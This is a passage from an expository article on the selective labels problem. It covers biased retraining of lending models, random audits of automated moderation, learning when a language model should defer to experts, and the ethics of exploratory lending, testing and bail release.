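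When the model is trained on everyone's outcomes, the best setting gives both groups a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and the lender approves them all. But if the model initially favours A even slightly, the lender approves only A, and all of A repays. Retraining on those loans pushes the number to its upper limit, which is set to 5 in the table. Loss is the usual training penalty, which grows as the model gives the actual outcome a lower probability.

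| | Trained on everyone | Retrained on approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of repayment, group A | 50% | 99.3% |
| Predicted chance of repayment, group B | 50% | 0.7% |
| Share of applicants approved | 100% | 10% |
| Average loss, group A | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| Average loss, all applicants | 0.69 | 4.5 |

The retrained model looks nearly perfect on the people it approves, but the lender refuses nine-tenths of applicants, and all of those refused would have repaid. A more flexible model could predict repayment for both groups, but the lender would still have no outcomes from group B to show that this prediction was right.

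In "performative prediction", a model changes the population it predicts, for example when a loan improves or damages someone's credit score. The example above doesn't depend on such a change. Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lending market in which approvals did affect credit scores. Retraining only on accepted applicants produced a model far from the one trained on complete data, and reusing data from earlier rounds did not help. Their own method came closest to the complete-data model. It assumes the worst about refused applicants, within limits based on how much repayment can differ between applicants with similar features. However, a lender with a fixed threshold cannot learn those limits from approved applicants alone. In one test, the researchers estimated them from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

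### Random audits

An institution can learn about automated cases by having people judge a random sample of them. Suppose a platform's model decides 100,000 posts a week without a moderator. How many of these the platform should audit depends on what it wants to know.

| Question about the automated posts | Random audits needed |
|---|---|
| Is the error rate below 1 per cent? (if the audit finds no errors) | 299 |
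| What is the error rate, to within half a point, if it is about 2 per cent? | about 3,000 |
| Would moderators be more accurate, if their true advantage is 2 points? | about 1,170 |
| Would moderators be more accurate, if their true advantage is half a point? | about 18,800 |

The first figure comes from solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05. If 1 per cent of posts were wrong, 299 random posts would contain no errors less than 5 per cent of the time. The second is 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005². The last two give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the advantage, using the formula

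n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the moderators' advantage and d is the share of posts on which exactly one of the two parties is right, here 6 per cent. At a minute per post, 3,000 audits take 50 hours and 18,800 take more than 300. The numbers would be almost the same for ten million posts, so audits are relatively cheap for large systems and expensive for small ones.

These statistical answers carry some risk of error, and certainty requires far more labels. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) examines how many labels are needed to establish which of two abstaining models is better, whatever the unread labels are. Under its assumptions, about half of the labels would be enough in hindsight, but any procedure that guarantees the right answer has to read almost all of them.

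When errors are rare, the platform can audit suspicious posts more heavily, as long as it records each post's chance of selection. It sets these chances itself, so it knows them exactly. Suppose it audits 1,000 of the 10,000 automated posts on which the model was least confident and finds 30 errors, then audits 500 of the other 90,000 and finds one. The estimated total is 30 × 10 + 1 × 180 = 480 errors, or 0.48 per cent. A single post accounts for 180 of these, so the platform should audit more of the 90,000 before relying on the total.

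Audits still need a trustworthy label for each post, which should come from a separate panel rather than the moderator whose accuracy is in question. Auditors should not see the model's answer, because wrong predictions strongly misled people in the Serengeti experiment. Mixing unmarked audit posts into the ordinary queue would keep moderators from treating them differently, but it adds to their workload and changes the mix of posts they see, and both can affect their accuracy.

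### Filling in decisions nobody requested

Ramgolam and colleagues' method predicts what an expert would have decided from a few examples of that expert's answers, which costs less than asking the expert each time. When it predicts that the expert would make a mistake, it picks one of the wrong labels at random. A deferral system trained on these predicted decisions soon performed almost as well as one trained on the full set of expert decisions.

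The experts in this test were synthetic. On the ten-category image sets, each expert was always right about eight categories and always wrong about the other two, so one example from each category was enough to fully describe an expert, and even the smallest training sets contained two. The errors of a radiologist who misses faint fractures when tired don't follow such a simple pattern. The examples were also spread evenly over the categories, whereas a working system logs expert decisions only on the cases it defers.

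This limitation is most serious when an evaluator wants to know whether the system beats the expert alone, because any improvement depends entirely on the automated cases. If the expert decided none of them, the method has to predict every expert decision in the comparison. The evaluator could test those predictions against real decisions by having the expert review a few hundred randomly chosen automated cases. Institutions with several experts need even more data. Leitão and colleagues note that if each of n fraud analysts reviewed every deferred purchase, the team could handle only 1/n as many purchases as it could with one analyst reviewing each.

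### Paying to see outcomes

An audit of a refused loan can show what a loan officer would have decided, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. To find that out, the lender has to make the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out when this is worth the cost for a group of applicants with identical records.

Let p be the estimated chance of repayment, based on n loans, and c the chance at which lending breaks even. A lender that earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default has c = 0.8. If V is the value of having the option to lend, then

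V(n, p) = max{0, p − c + γ[p · V(n+1, (np+1)/(n+1)) + (1 − p) · V(n+1, np/(n+1))]}.

The zero is the value of refusing. The term p − c is the expected profit on the next loan, in units of $500 here. The terms in square brackets are the value of lending later, once the lender has observed one more outcome, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later profits.

Suppose that three of the first four borrowers repaid. The estimated repayment rate is then 75 per cent, so the next loan loses $25 on average. But if the next two borrowers repay, which has a 60 per cent chance on these estimates, the estimated rate rises to 83 per cent and each later loan earns about $17 on average. With γ = 0.99, those later loans are worth about $1,670 at that point. The lender could therefore make the next loan, make another only if that one is repaid, and then lend to everyone only if both are repaid. This strategy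 is worth about $955 on average, even though its first loan is expected to lose money.

Now suppose that 300 of 400 borrowers repaid. The estimate is again 75 per cent, but it would take 100 repayments in a row to reach 80 per cent. The lender would learn almost nothing from one more outcome, so it should refuse. Wei proves that, in general, the lowest estimate at which the lender should lend starts below the break-even point and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate, because each further outcome is less likely to change the decision.

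Once a lender following this rule stops lending to a group, it never starts again, because it gets no new outcomes from that group. A few early defaults can therefore permanently shut out a group of good borrowers. The rule is best for a lender that values early profits more than later ones. Wei shows that a lender that cares only about long-run average profit should always keep some chance of approving people, whatever the evidence so far.

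Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, extends the method to applicants with different records. If applicants fall into a limited number of types, the lender runs a separate rule for each type. Otherwise, a classifier supplies the estimates and a measure of their uncertainty.

### Learning from busy experts

In some systems, only deferral reveals the right answer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) studies this problem for a language model that answers questions and can pass them to a queue of experts. The system can check the model's answer only by deferring the question and waiting for an expert to reach it, but every deferred question lengthens the queue.

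The system groups questions by a confidence score, such as how many of 20 attempts by the model gave the same answer. If the model's accuracy at each score were known, the best rule would be to defer whenever

cost of an error × (1 − accuracy) > cost of the expert's time + cost of the extra delay.

Suppose an error carries a loss of 1, an expert review carries a loss of 0.25, and there is never a queue. The system should then use the model's answer at a given score only if the model is at least 75 per cent accurate at that score. If the true accuracy is 60 per cent, the first reviewed answer still has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If it is, a system that relies on the observed average will estimate the accuracy at 100 per cent, stop deferring at that score, and never collect the labels that would correct the estimate.

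Saketos and colleagues avoid this by acting on a cautious lower limit for the model's accuracy. With 100,000 questions planned, their formula would require 49 correct answers in a row before the system in this example first used the model's answer at that score. The method also allows for the length of the queue. They proved that its extra loss, compared with knowing the accuracies from the start, grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, provided the accuracies are not too close to the threshold for deferring.

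In simulations using three sets of real questions, the cautious method's advantage was greatest on medical questions, where the confidence score was a poor indicator of accuracy. Even when all 20 attempts at a question agreed, the two models were right only 79 and 68 per cent of the time. On these questions, relying on the score without adjustment led to 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the best version of the cautious method.

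The analysis assumes that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each score never changes. If new kinds of question make the model less accurate at a score where the system has nearly stopped deferring, the operator will have few labels with which to detect the decline. The operator would still need random audits at every score, however reliable the model has been.

### Who bears the cost of exploring

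Exploration is easiest to justify when it adds a second opinion without changing what happens to anyone. A moderator can review a random sample of the posts that the system handled automatically without harming their authors, and may correct some mistakes. Exploration raises an ethical problem when an institution has to treat someone differently to learn the outcome.

To measure the repayment rate among applicants it would normally refuse to within 10 percentage points, a lender must make about 96 loans to them. If half of the borrowers default, the lender in the earlier example loses $14,400. Wei notes that a default can also damage a borrower's creditworthiness, so the 48 people who default may be harmed too. To limit the harm, the lender can write off the debts or offer smaller loans, although people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one. But refusing to make these loans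 also harms people. In the example from Valdrighi and colleagues, nine-tenths of applicants are denied loans they would have repaid, and the lender never finds out. They leave the question of the social harm from deploying worse models to gather data to future work.

How these drawbacks compare depends on which action reveals the outcome. In lending, that action is granting the loan, which the applicant asked for. In medicine, it may be an invasive test, such as catheterisation, that exposes a probably healthy patient to risk for the benefit of future patients. Doctors should get the patient's consent, and should test at random only where there is real doubt about whether the test is worthwhile. In bail cases, the action is release, which benefits the defendant but puts other people at risk, and those people cannot consent.

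A court that automates routine bail cases could still send a random share of them to its judges. If the model makes better decisions than the judges, some of those defendants would be worse off. But a judge would decide each of their cases, and because some judges are more lenient than others, the court would continue to observe outcomes for some people the model would have detained.
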